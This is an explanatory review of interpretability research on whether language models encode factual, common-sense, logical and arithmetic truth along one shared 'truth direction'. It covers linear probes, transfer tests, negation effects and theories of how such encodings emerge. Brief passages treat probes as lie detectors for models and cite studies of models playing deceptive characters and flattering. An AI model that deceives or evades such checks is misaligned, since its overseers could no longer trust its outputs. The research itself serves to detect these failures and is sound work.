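# Do factual, common-sense and logical truths share one internal representation in language models?

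## What a truth direction is and what counts as a kind of truth

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can read from any model whose weights are public. Since about 2022, several groups have trained simple classifiers on these numbers to tell true text from false, often successfully. Many of these classifiers need only one direction in the space that the numbers span, with true statements lying further along it than false ones. Researchers call this a truth direction. They are interested largely because such a classifier could flag a model's errors or lies without anyone checking the output against an outside source.

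"The city of Paris is in France" is a fact about the world. "A wine glass will probably break if it falls onto a stone floor" is common sense. "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" is a law of logic, and "37 + 15 = 52" is arithmetic. People settle the first from memory, the second from experience of how objects behave, the third by reasoning about form, and the fourth by adding. Researchers disagree about whether a language model represents all four as true in the same way. If it does, a detector trained on easy facts about cities should also work on proofs and sums. If each kind of truth has its own direction, the detector will fail on proofs and sums, perhaps without anyone noticing.

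Published answers conflict. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found evidence that large enough models have a general, linear representation of truth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". The two groups measured different things, which explains part of the conflict, so definitions matter more here than usual.

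### Activations, layers and the last token

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of *d* numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, *d* is 4,096. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. At each token, a layer computes an update from the current list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the update to the current list. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation, written *h* below, is the list at one layer and one token, and it is a point in a space of *d* dimensions.

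Every probing study has to choose a layer and a token. Most read the last token of the statement, because only then has the model processed the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark tested this choice with a patching experiment on models of the LLaMA-2 family. They gave a model a few statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then ran the same text with Toronto in place of Chicago and saved the activations. They swapped these into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far each swap pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". Three groups of activations mattered: those over the city's name, those over the statement's last word and the full stop after it, and those at the very end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Marks and Tegmark took the second group to hold the truth value. In the 70-billion-parameter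 model, the pattern held for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish translations.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) explains why it is safer to read a model's activations at the full stop than at the last word. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" end in different words, so a classifier reading the last word may be separating "star" from "planet", whereas the full stop is the same in both sentences. When Vicidomini left it off, a faint separation of true from false appeared in six small models before the first layer, which can only come from the words themselves.

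Other studies use different tokens and layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over all tokens of a statement at layer 33 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses the activation at the final token at layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Studies that disagree about "the" truth direction may therefore be examining quite different points in the computation.

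### Linear probes

A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

The probe classifies a statement as true if its score is positive and false if its score is negative. The weight vector *w* is the probe's direction, and the constant *b* sets the cut-off. Such a classifier can do very little computation, so if it works, the model has already done most of the computation needed to tell true from false.

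The simplest way to find *w* is the difference of means. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. The commoner method is logistic regression, which searches for the weights that put the labelled examples on the correct side of the boundary. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write the search as

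$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a true example and −1 for a false one. The logarithm is large when an example lies on the wrong side and close to zero when it lies well inside the right one. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

The two methods can return different directions from the same data. Suppose some feature unrelated to truth varies a good deal among the statements, and its direction is neither parallel nor perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts *w* away from that feature to separate true from false statements better, so *w* no longer points in the truth direction. The difference of means keeps the truth direction but separates the statements less well. Marks and Tegmark improve its boundary, for test data that resembles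 the training data, by scoring with $w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$, where *w* is now the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. Two probes can therefore have different weights even if the model has only one representation of truth.

### AUROC and transfer

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three true statements score 5, 3 and 1 and two false ones score 4 and 0, the true statement scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but in reverse order.

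AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, but some studies instead report accuracy, which does. A probe can rank every true statement above every false one and still misclassify half of the statements because *b* is off. Bürger and colleagues had a mild version of this problem because affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different cut-offs.

Transfer means training a probe on one set of statements and testing it, unchanged, on another. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe correctly classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

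### Kinds of truth

A kind of truth is a category of claims grouped by what makes them true. Five of the categories below come from Ying and colleagues' FLEED dataset, and arithmetic comes from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026).

| Kind | What makes a claim true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World fact (empirical) | How the world is | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
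| Definition | What the words mean | A triangle has three sides |
| Logic | The form of the inference | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Arithmetic | The result of a calculation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Fiction | What happens in a story | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethics | What people generally recognise as right | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

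Papers differ in how they classify similar statements. Ying and colleagues classify "99 < 100" as logic, while Marks and Tegmark include "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" as a false statement in their factual data. A test of transfer from facts to logic may therefore use nearly the same sentences in both categories. Fiction also has to be classified, because a claim about Frodo can be true in the book and false in the world. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) handles this by separating factuality, which is agreement with world knowledge, from truthfulness relative to a context.

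Two other distinctions are independent of the categories in the table. The first is between simple statements and compound ones, which are built from simpler statements with "not", "and" or "or", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The truth of a compound statement follows from the truth of its parts. Those parts can be facts about geography, so a probe's success on compound statements about cities does not show that it works on laws of logic. The second distinction is between recalled and computed truth. A model can recall where Paris is, but it has to work out whether 37 + 15 is 52, or whether exactly two cities on a list of five are in Germany. Counting the German cities relies only on world facts but still takes several steps.

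In this literature, "common sense" covers at least three things. The first is everyday physical knowledge, as in the statement about the wine glass. The second is the reasoning needed to answer some multiple-choice questions. Winogrande, one of the ten datasets Orgad and colleagues used, offers two candidate words for a gap in a sentence, and choosing between them takes some grasp of the situation. The third is moral judgment. Ying and colleagues took their ethical examples from the "commonsense" part of ETHICS, a benchmark in which each item describes an action, and paired each description with the verdict "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". We can't assume that a result for one of these senses holds for the other two without testing it.

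Most of these experiments also label every claim either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third label, "neither", and report that 16 open models carry a signal for it that is distinct from those for true and false. Marks and Tegmark avoided the problem by using simple, uncontroversial statements in their main datasets and by dropping from one test set any claim that people had marked as neither true nor false. Statements with clear labels produce clearer geometry, but everyday claims are seldom so easy to label.

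### Input truth and answer correctness

The labels discussed so far describe input truth, which is whether a statement given to the model is true. For example, a researcher feeds the model "The city of Paris is in France" and tests whether a probe can tell that it is true. Answer correctness is instead a property of the model's own output. In Orgad and colleagues' set-up, the model freely answers a question such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" The researchers compare its answer with a reference ("Hartford") and label it 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The probe then predicts that label from the model's activations over its own words.

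The truth of a statement and the correctness of a model's answer are easy to confuse, but a probe for one may not work for the other. Labels for answer correctness depend on what a particular model replied, so the same questions can produce different datasets for different models. Marks and Tegmark exclude question answering, so they treat "What country is Paris in? France" as having no truth value. Poulis and colleagues make the same distinction and classify the work of both Orgad's group and Azizian's group as studying answer correctness. Ying and colleagues use an intermediate setup. For most of their claims, a user asks the model to state a fact and the claim appears as the model's reply, though the model did not write it.

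Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, distinguishes whether a model's answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct when asked afterwards. For example, a model may answer 197 to 14 × 14 and then, when asked whether that is right, give "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Lu collected cases where the two labels disagree in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The direction tied to the model's own judgement transferred between mathematics and questions about film actors, but the direction tied to actual correctness did not. A correctness probe that transfers well may therefore be tracking the model's judgement.

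### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that all kinds of truth share one direction. If so, a probe trained on city facts should also rank laws of logic and sums correctly. On sums, it should do about as well as a probe trained on them, provided that the model can tell right sums from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues looked for such a direction under the name "universal truthfulness hyperplane". The hyperplane is the flat boundary where a probe's score is zero.

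Orgad's and Azizian's groups argue that different kinds of truth have separate directions. If so, a probe trained on one kind should score about 0.5 on another, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Training on many kinds should not help with a kind left out, and Azizian and colleagues saw large drops in score when they left out each of their seven datasets in turn. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also reports nearly perpendicular directions across tasks. But all three studies concern answer correctness, and their tasks differ in format and topic as well as in kind of truth.

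Ying and colleagues propose that some truth directions are shared by all kinds of truth, some are common to a few kinds, and some are specific to one. A probe trained on one kind would then pick up a blend of shared and specific directions, so it should transfer unevenly to other kinds, depending on the blend. Training on more kinds should reduce the share of specific directions and improve transfer to new kinds. After an experimenter removes the shared directions, a new probe should still find a direction that works for a single kind.

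Neither pure hypothesis predicts a score far below 0.5, since perpendicular directions give scores near 0.5, the same as guessing. A score that low requires a feature that is stronger in true statements of one kind and in false statements of another. Marks and Tegmark suggest close association as a candidate. Paris and France are closely associated, so the feature is equally strong in the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France".

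### Why a failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction

A two-dimensional example shows how a probe trained on factual statements can rank logical truths below logical falsehoods. Suppose that false statements of every kind have an average activation of (0, 0), that factual truth shifts the activation by (1, 2), and that logical truth shifts it by (1, −2). A difference-of-means probe trained on factual statements gets the direction (1, 2). On this direction, factual truths score 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 on average, while logical truths score 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, below the logical falsehoods at 0. If the points scatter only a little around their averages, the probe's AUROC on logical statements is close to 0.

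If we score the same points along (1, 0), truths of both kinds score 1 and falsehoods score 0, so this one direction classifies both. The factual probe did not find it because, among factual statements, the second number separates true from false as reliably as the first, and by a wider margin. Training on equal numbers of factual and logical statements would have fixed this, because the average true statement would then be at (1, 0), and the difference of means would be exactly (1, 0).

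Real models show the same pattern with negation. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation of a statement on topic *i* by

$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and *p*, the polarity, is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The general direction $t_G$ plays the part of (1, 0). The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ plays the part of (0, 2) and changes sign with "not". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, $t_G$ separated true from false at an AUROC of 0.98 over affirmative and negated statements together, while $t_P$ scored near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. Vicidomini measured the whole sequence in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A direction fitted to affirmative facts scored 0.981 on other affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, and a general direction brought the negated facts back up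 to 0.954. Size matters too: *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) lists published probes that, trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", had an accuracy of 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.55 in the 70-billion one.

One direction can also classify two kinds of truth whose shifts have nothing in common. Suppose factual truth shifts activations by (1, 0) and logical truth by (0, 1). The direction (1, 1) classifies both. In general, if the shifts are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some direction gives them all the same positive score. With a handful of kinds and thousands of dimensions, such a direction is nearly guaranteed to exist, though scatter in the activations may make it less accurate. A probe that works on every kind in its training set is therefore weak evidence that the model has one representation of truth, and Ying and colleagues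 allow that their own general direction may be a sum of specific ones. It is a harder test to apply the probe to a kind of truth that was not in its training set. If a third kind shifted activations along a third axis, its true and false statements would both score 0 on (1, 1, 0).

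## Why a model might form one truth direction or several

A language model learns to predict the next token from text that mixes facts with errors, myths and fiction, with no labels for which sentences are true. Any truth direction it forms therefore needs explaining, and different explanations lead to different expectations about whether one direction covers facts, common sense, logic and arithmetic.

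### Why tracking truth improves prediction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They suppose that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. If a text has just called the moon landing a hoax, a model that represents this claim as false can assign a higher probability to another false claim, such as that the Earth is flat.

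They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles whose events annotators had labelled for factuality. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certainly false". If false events did not cluster, both events in a random pair would be false about 0.044% of the time, but for pairs from the same article the figure was 0.09%. This is weak evidence that false claims cluster, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. For example, an accurate report that a minister did not resign contains a "false" event.

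Ravfogel and colleagues then generated artificial training text in which they controlled the clustering. Each example has four parts, *x y x′ y′*, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject *x* has one correct attribute, *g(x)*. With probability ρ both attributes in an example are correct, and otherwise both are random. Whether the first pair is true therefore indicates whether the second is.

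Consider a model that has memorised *g* and now has to predict *y′*. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give *g(x′)* a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the other attributes. If it checks the first pair, it can put all its probability on *g(x′)* after a true pair and spread it evenly after a false one. With many possible attributes, the average saving in prediction loss approaches

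$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The saving is one bit when half the examples are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. It is zero when all are true, because there is nothing to track.

### How one layer turns a mismatch into a direction

To explain why truth should appear as a direction, which the incentive does not, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer. For each token, the model averages information from that token and the ones before it, transforms the average with a weight matrix, and adds the result to the token's own vector. It then normalises by dividing the sum by its length.

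During training the weight matrix learns two habits. For a subject, it adds the remembered attribute and subtracts the subject itself. For an attribute, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute itself. A token that has attended to both *x* and *y* therefore receives a multiple of

$$\zeta(x,y) = -\alpha_1 e_x+\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)}+\beta_1u_{g(x)}-\beta_2u_y$$

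Here *e* and *u* are a token's input and output vectors, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject whose correct attribute is *y*, and α and β are positive weights. For "capital of France, Paris", the first two terms refer to the same subject and the last two to the same attribute, so each pair cancels. For "capital of France, Rome", the terms in each pair refer to different things, so nothing cancels. A false statement therefore leaves a longer vector than a true one.

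Although the vectors for true and false statements differ in length in this model, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate them before the normalisation step. A two-dimensional example shows why, and how normalisation helps. The first number is a part that every statement has in common, and the second is whatever fails to cancel. A true statement sits at (1, 0), and two false ones at (1, 2) and (1, −2). The true point lies midway between the false ones, so no straight line can put it on one side and both of them on the other. Dividing each point by its length leaves the true one at (1, 0) and moves the false ones to (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89), so the first number now separates them.

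Normalisation also scales up the shorter vector, which raises the score of the remembered attribute *g(x′)* relative to other candidates. The model's predictions improve because this makes it more confident in its memory after a true pair.

### Memorising first, separating later

In a second set of experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of the network, including the attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with 99% of examples true. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even after a false pair, where that confidence was unwarranted. A linear probe could tell true from false only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. At roughly the same time, the model lowered its confidence after false pairs. This order makes sense because a model can't detect a wrong attribute until it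 has stored the right one. With 99.9% of the text true, the separation appeared even later, and with no false text it never appeared.

Small transformers of two to nine layers learned in the same order from English sentences in CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual claims. Ravfogel and colleagues then gave a pretrained model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, sentences about which language a person speaks. The model gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, as the hypothesis predicts. They also used snapshots saved during the training of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, to test whether the probe could distinguish preceding statements that were all true from ones that were all false.

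| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia the truth signal grew alongside memorisation rather than after it, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. Ravfogel and colleagues also did not find that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. Results from the pretrained models therefore support the claim that false context matters, but not the mechanism of the one-layer model.

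### How far the argument reaches

This work covers one kind of truth, one relation at a time. The artificial text has a single table of subjects and attributes. Each transformer trained on English was given one relation, such as where people work. Ravfogel and colleagues did not train models on logic or arithmetic, and they leave generalisation between relations to future work.

The argument could extend to more kinds of claims under two conditions. First, a false claim about one subject, such as geography, must make a false claim about another, such as medicine, more likely nearby, because otherwise a signal shared by the two would not reduce the model's prediction loss. Second, the model must be able to recall or compute its own answer to compare with the text.

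One feature of the one-layer model does favour a shared truth direction. The model makes a separate comparison for every subject, but normalisation turns every mismatch into the same change, a smaller common part. If a larger model checked sums by a similar cancellation, the truth of those sums could show up along the same direction as the truth of facts, even though the calculation didn't rely on memory. Nobody has shown that real models do this.

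### Truthful and untruthful authors

An older explanation is based on who wrote the text. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model groups sources with similar styles and beliefs. Sources that are usually right form a truthful persona, and sources that are often wrong form an untruthful one. On this account, the model infers from the context which persona is writing and continues accordingly. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their own hypothesis as a simpler version of this one that does not rely on wording and style.

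Joshi and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers on equations from invented authors. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning. For example, "op(3, 2)" might correctly equal 5, but an author who wrongly subtracts would write 1. One version of the data included authors who were reliable on every operator, while in the other, each author was right about only some operators, with little overlap between authors. The researchers then introduced a new author who was right about three operators and tested how the model expected that author to use a fourth. The model predicted correct answers when its training data included generally reliable authors. Otherwise, it mostly predicted wrong answers, because the known author most similar to the new one got the fourth operator wrong.

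The hypothesis therefore predicts a shared direction for claims that the same author would get right. A reference work that is right about capitals is usually right about boiling points too, so a model can use one signal for both. But a conspiracy site may be wrong about vaccines and still get arithmetic right, so its errors about vaccines are little help in predicting whether its sums are correct. Hardly anyone denies the laws of logic or everyday facts about falling glasses, whatever else they believe. By this reasoning, contested facts should share a direction with each other more readily than with arithmetic, logic or common sense. Joshi and colleagues did not test that comparison.

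Joshi and colleagues' evidence from a real language model is suggestive but mixed. They tested Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA. A probe that read only the question predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%. Fine-tuning on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated ones from 39% to 74%. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. They note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, a pattern the model could learn without any notion of truth. The probe also did better on economics than on stereotypes, and they suggest that there may be many smaller clusters of truthful authors.

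Mahadik and Skapars (2026) applied the idea to dishonest behaviour in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* They had Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters play honest characters, such as a fact checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. They found the main directions along which the models' activations differed between characters and trained probes on only those directions. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations. The datasets tested deception and flattery, so the result does not show that different kinds of truth share a persona.

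Neither hypothesis implies that training favors truth as such. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from copying the training frequencies. When the errors all followed one false rule, the main experiments found no preference for the correct solution at any model size. A myth that many authors repeat in the same form is more like the false rule than like random error. If the people who believe it are otherwise reliable, training may do little to place the myth on the false side of any truth direction.

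### Different machinery for facts and sums

The case for several directions begins with how models produce different kinds of answers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They replaced the output of individual components with their output on a different problem to find which ones the answer depended on. In the 8-billion model, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers, 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of the model's performance. Each neuron follows a crude rule. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. The combined effect of many such neurons gives 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this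 a "bag of heuristics".

Even within arithmetic, about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to that operation. A linear probe could read the answer only at the last token and only from layer 16 onward in the 8-billion-parameter model, so a truth probe at an earlier layer might detect nothing for a sum that the model later gets right.

The arithmetic neurons work like small memories, in which a pattern in the input triggers a stored output, so sums may come from a kind of lookup, as facts do. Nikankin and colleagues did not compare these neurons with the ones that recall facts, so their results don't show whether facts and sums have separate truth signals. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found that in five models the components that handle arithmetic were largely separate from those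 that handle language tasks, but these were tasks such as judging grammar, not factual recall.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a grouping that doesn't follow the simple division. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, they estimated how sharply prediction loss responds, on average, to a change along each direction in the weights. The loss responds strongly to changes along directions that many texts rely on, and weakly to changes along those with only a few narrow uses. They removed the directions with weak responses from three late layers and measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

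| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |

The edit impaired factual recall and arithmetic but preserved logic and performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of common-sense reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model reproduced every step of the original solution but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. If truth representations were divided in the same way as these abilities, we would expect facts and arithmetic to share one truth direction, and logic and common sense to share another.

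The argument is weakest in its step from separate machinery to separate truth directions, since separate machinery allows separate directions but does not require them. Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so the components that recall capitals and those that add numbers could both write along a common direction. Training would encourage this if later layers used the result in the same way, for example to decide how confident the next prediction should be. Judging an answer is also a different task from producing one. To judge "37 + 15 = 52", a model has to compare its own answer with the number in the statement, and the same comparison step might also work for statements about cities.

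### Features that accompany truth

Researchers can also find several directions because each probe has learned something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, trace the problem to the data. Researchers need undisputed claims to train a probe, and the true ones are usually also easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists. A probe that scores perfectly on them could be using any of these properties, or how plausible a sentence sounds. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier tests, probes that had classified over 80% of common facts correctly fell to 40–60% when the data included negated sentences, even after some training on other negated sentences.

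Even in a model with a single truth direction, probes will find different directions if one trained on cities learns what most people believe and one trained on sums learns which numbers look about right. A probe that transfers from facts to common sense may be tracking whether a statement is widely accepted, since true statements of both kinds tend to be.

### Uniformity as a requirement for belief

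The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein ask when an internal representation counts as belief-like. They propose four requirements, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to get right. It should be coherent, so that a model that strongly accepts "Paris is in France" strongly rejects "Paris is not in France". The model should use it to produce its output. And it should be uniform, meaning that the same method of reading it works for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.

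Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement is strict. A model fails it if it stores truth along one line for all subjects but places true statements at the positive end for geography and at the negative end for arithmetic, because anyone using the probe would have to know the subject before interpreting the score. A direction that adds up several specific ones also fails if it works on the kinds of truth in its training data but not on new kinds. They want a representation that lets us read a model's beliefs in domains where we don't already have the answers.

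A model that fails the requirement could still have one accurate signal for geography and another for arithmetic, and use both to generate text. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that such a model tracks the truth piecemeal. It has beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Its internal states are harder to interpret because a probe that works on cities would be no evidence about what the model represents as true in medicine or law.

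To show such a failure of uniformity, an experimenter has to choose claims that the model can demonstrably get right and train the probe on more than one kind of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the result depends on the tools available. Marks and Tegmark found that truth becomes readable at later layers as statements grow more complex, which looks like a failure of uniformity when the probe is fixed at one layer. The same model could pass if researchers had a rule for choosing in advance which layer to read for each sentence, provided they could apply it to a new kind of claim without first knowing which claims of that kind are true.

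## Factual statements joined with "not", "and" and "or"

The easiest way to test a truth direction is to keep the facts the same and change only the grammar. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" depend on the same geographical fact, so a model that can judge one has the knowledge to judge the other. If a probe classifies the plain sentences correctly but fails on the negated ones, missing knowledge can't be the reason. Either the probe has learned something other than truth, or the model represents truth differently in the two kinds of sentence.

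### The first classifiers and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled true and false sentences on subjects such as chemical elements, animals, inventors and companies. They recorded a language model's activation at an internal layer for each sentence, and trained a small neural network to predict from it whether the sentence was true. This classifier was more flexible than a linear probe and had high accuracy, but Bürger and colleagues point out that all its training sentences were affirmative.

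In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the classifier on sentences with "not" inserted, which makes each true sentence false and each false one true. The classifier failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training sentences but not beyond them. A more flexible classifier doesn't prevent this, because affirmative sentences alone don't provide enough information to distinguish "this is true" from "these two things belong together".

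Their result did not settle whether language models lack a general truth direction or whether the classifier had missed one.

### Transfer between cities, translations and numbers

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets with this question in mind. From a list of large cities, they made about 1,500 sentences saying which country a city is in, one true and one false for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences, so that a country's name alone doesn't indicate whether a sentence is true. They added 354 sentences translating Spanish words, and 1,980 sentences for each of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They also negated the city and translation sentences with "not", and joined pairs of city sentences in the forms "It is the case both that … and that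 …" and "It is the case either that … or that …".

Before training any probes, they plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13-billion model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion model, they separated along the same direction for both phrases.

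Marks and Tegmark explain the opposite directions as they do for negation, by a feature that accompanies truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. For numbers, one such feature could be that the first number is larger. This holds for every true "larger than" sentence and every false "smaller than" sentence, so a probe trained only on "larger than" sentences can't distinguish the feature from truth. Training on both forms removes the ambiguity, because the feature then accompanies truth in half the sentences and falsehood in the other half.

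Marks and Tegmark's probes had these accuracies in the two larger models:

| Training sentences | Test sentences | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 7% | 55% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 96% | 99% |

An accuracy of 7% is a nearly complete reversal, since flipping every answer would give 93%. The 55% in the larger model looks like guessing, which is odd because the plots show a common direction. The cut-off may partly explain this, since Marks and Tegmark found that many of their training sets did not determine the best cut-off.

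The second row is better evidence for a shared direction. A probe that had seen only comparisons of numbers classified 97% of Spanish translations correctly, although the two kinds of sentence share no topic or template. The third row rules out one alternative explanation, that the probe tracks how probable a sentence is. In the 70-billion-parameter model, truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for translations but at −0.89 for negated translations. Similarly, the country to which the model gives the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked probability would therefore tend to get the negated translations wrong, but this one got 99% of them right. Adding the directions to the activations also changed the models' answers.

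### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Marks and Tegmark showed that training on negated sentences helps, but not whether the probe then finds one direction that serves both polarities or a compromise between two. Bürger and colleagues took up that question. They found that the truth signal needs two directions, a general one and a polarity-sensitive one. The most direct way to compute these, which Vicidomini uses, starts from the mean activations of four groups: affirmative true, affirmative false, negated true and negated false statements, written AT, AF, NT and NF. Subtracting false from true within each polarity gives two truth directions:

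$$t_A=\mu_{AT}-\mu_{AF},\qquad t_N=\mu_{NT}-\mu_{NF}$$

The general direction is their normalised sum, and the polarity-sensitive direction is their normalised difference:

$$t_G=\frac{t_A+t_N}{\lVert t_A+t_N\rVert},\qquad t_P=\frac{t_A-t_N}{\lVert t_A-t_N\rVert}$$

Bürger and colleagues instead fit both vectors by least squares to the labels for truth (τ) and polarity (*p*). When the four groups are the same size, the two methods give the same directions.

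The name "polarity-sensitive" can mislead, because $t_P$ does not indicate whether a sentence contains "not". For that, Bürger and colleagues train a separate direction that points from negated to affirmative statements. Position along $t_P$ depends on the product τ*p*, which four sentences about Paris make clearer:

| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (*p*) | τ*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
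| The city of Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product is +1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, with or without "not". So $t_P$ marks whether the claim would be true if we removed any "not". The "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed would show the same pattern, and we can't distinguish the two interpretations from the averages alone.

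We can now work out when a probe trained on affirmative statements reverses. Let *G* be the sum $t_A+t_N$ and *P* the difference $t_A-t_N$, both before normalising. Then $t_A=(G+P)/2$ and $t_N=(G-P)/2$. If we score negated statements with the affirmative probe, the gap between the average true one and the average false one is

$$t_A\cdot t_N=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\lVert G\rVert^2-\lVert P\rVert^2\right)$$

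When *G* is longer than *P*, the gap is positive and the probe transfers. When they are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe does not separate true from false on average. When *P* is longer, the gap is negative and the probe ranks negated falsehoods above negated truths. The probe can therefore reverse even in a model that has a general direction.

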